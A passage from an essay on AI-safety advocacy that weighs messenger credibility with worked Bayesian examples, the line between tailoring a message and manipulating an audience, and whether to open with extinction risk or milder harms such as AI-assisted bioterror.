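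Frightened people with no political outlet may also turn to violence. After one attack inspired by warnings of AI doom, Transformer suggested that the violence may have been a foreseeable result of warning people before building a broad coalition to turn their fear and anger into political action. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. One attack is weak evidence of how most people respond, but it is another reason to pair a warning with something lawful and worthwhile to do.

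### Messengers with something to gain

Republicans such as Cruz suspected AI companies of exaggerating the danger to get rules that would keep out competitors, and many people on the left suspect the same. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) call the reaction to Coxon's warning "mass panic". They suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic, which were spending investors' money very quickly, might want a slowdown for financial reasons, and that letting the largest companies coordinate one would create a cartel. They would rather use existing laws.

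Another familiar objection from the left is that distant catastrophes get too much attention and present dangers too little. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says this has always been true of Anthropic in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Ball told 80,000 Hours that some progressives' disbelief comes from a dislike of large technology companies, which makes them unwilling to accept that those companies are about to do something important.

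An interest does not make a claim false, but it does make the claim weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener puts the chance of serious danger at 10%. A company that gains from alarm would issue a warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. After hearing the warning, the listener should put the chance of danger at

(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 13%

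Now suppose that an employee would resign and give up valuable shares 20% of the time if the danger were real, but only 2% of the time if it were not. After such a resignation the figure should be

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 53%

The employee's warning moves the listener much further because it is expensive to give. However, the calculation probably overstates how much the warning should count, because giving up shares is good evidence that employees are sincere, but those who are sincere and mistaken also resign.

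People can accept an AI company's warning and still distrust the company. In November 2026, just before Anthropic sold shares to the public, a group of well-known people signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors while racing to build the technology it warns about. The signatories included Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction that ControlAI shows to parliamentarians, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed too.

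According to Hashim and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, who runs that centre, said many AI safety groups privately agreed with the statement but feared losing funding or relationships if they signed it. He named none of them, so nobody can check how many there were. If he is right, the field is less independent than it looks from outside. Advocates are already accused of holding opinions that rich donors pay for, and Anthropic's gift to Public First Action makes that accusation harder to answer. Advocates can weaken it by publishing their funding, criticising funders when they deserve it, and letting people with no stake in the industry make the case. One reader of the essay on political will advised never paying people to contact their representatives, because opponents would describe it as buying regulation.

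### Tailoring or manipulation

An advocate who appeals to each audience's values may end up telling each one something different. A fair test is whether the advocate would stand by every statement in front of all the audiences at once.

Ball told 80,000 Hours that he entered AI policy to defend open models because he feared that a few companies would hold too much power. In his articles he wrote more about innovation, since readers found that argument easier to accept. He believed both arguments, so someone who read the articles and then heard the interview would learn another reason for his position and find no contradiction.

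Suppose an advocate tells Republicans that safety testing will help America outrun China, and tells European diplomats that the same tests will slow the race. At least one of those claims is probably false, and the advocate would be embarrassed if each group learned what the other had been told. They often can, because speeches to one audience end up online.

Geoffrey Miller's speech to conservatives is a harder case. He says he emphasises work and marriage when he talks to conservatives and would emphasise inequality when he talks to liberals. Choosing among sincere concerns is honest. But he also told his audience that the big AI companies want people to have their most important relationships with AI systems. A critic replied that this was untrue of most of them, since several train their models to refuse romantic or sexual role-play. If Miller believed the claim, he might repeat it to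 any audience and so pass the test, even if the critic is right. Speakers should therefore imagine that the audience includes someone who knows the facts and wants to contradict the speaker.

True statements can still mislead by what they leave out. For example, an advocate might campaign for rules on children's chatbots mainly in the hope of stopping superintelligence later. Everything the advocate says about children may be accurate, yet parents might feel used if they learned the plan. One test is whether people would still support the request if they knew the advocate's main reason for making it. If they would not, the advocate is relying on their ignorance. Most parents probably would still support a measure that is good for children in any case.

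An issue can become attached to one party even when its advocates are honest, and Democrats were already more worried about AI than Republicans. One reader of the essay on political will hoped that someone would make AI part of the Democrats' populist message, which might win votes in that party and lose them in the other. Miller says he wants to avoid this, and that both sides should hear arguments they find about equally appealing. But his speech blamed liberals for much of the danger. His critic suggested telling conservatives that even liberals worried about people's attachment to chatbots, which would make the same point while presenting the concern as shared. Since moral reframing has had modest effects in the larger experiments, an advocate has little to gain from a version that would insult the other party.

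### Naming extinction or starting with something milder

ControlAI's signatures show that many legislators will listen to someone who mentions extinction at the start. Other advocates report the opposite. A commenter with contacts in Washington could not name anyone who had persuaded a political professional by explaining superintelligence, self-improvement and loss of control. The commenter had succeeded with a story about terrorists using an unsafe AI system to make a virus that kills millions or billions. Legislators already fear nuclear weapons and remember Covid-19, so neither danger sounds like science fiction to them.

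A trial by Social Change Lab, which another commenter described, helps explain this. The researchers tested which of 11 harms from AI made about 3,500 participants willing to act. Extinction resonated least. But reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did, perhaps because people could see how the deaths would happen. Anger, unlike anxiety, predicted action.

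Caution has drawbacks that are harder to notice. One reader criticised CeSIA, the think tank behind the essay, for leaving the risks off its website. The reader argued that a parliamentary aide who looked up the group after a meeting would conclude that the danger could not be real, because a serious organisation would have mentioned it. CeSIA's founder replied that the website accounted for about 1% of the group's impact and mainly served to help it gain access.

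The milder pitch may also produce a law that deals only with the milder risk. The commenter with the terrorist story hoped that the experts who draft legislation would add the other dangers once leaders cared about the subject, but had little confidence in this. The executive order that followed Mythos is evidence against it. Officials had worried about cyberattacks, and according to the essay on political will, the order did not address biological risks or loss of control. The essay also warns that officials who never understood the reason for a recommendation will drop it at the first inconvenience.

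The largest test of plain speaking began with Coxon's resignation post, which drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, added that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Many readers took his remark for a terrible blunder or a marketing trick shortly before the share sale. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* treated it as a threat. Yet millions also heard it as the kind of safety warning they would expect to ground an aircraft. Hubinger was describing a danger that his own employer was helping to create, so the hostility is weaker evidence of how people would respond to an independent scientist.

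That distinction matters to groups that fear losing their access. The essay acknowledges that international institutions are reluctant to give pure advocacy organisations much access, and says it can be sensible to hold back in a first meeting, especially when a useful measure does not depend on belief in catastrophe. A group in that position can invite someone else to speak plainly. AI Safety Connect, which organises events alongside international AI summits, gave a platform to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of doom at 99.999%. Some policymakers in the audience were shaken, according to the essay, but there is no record of what they did afterwards.
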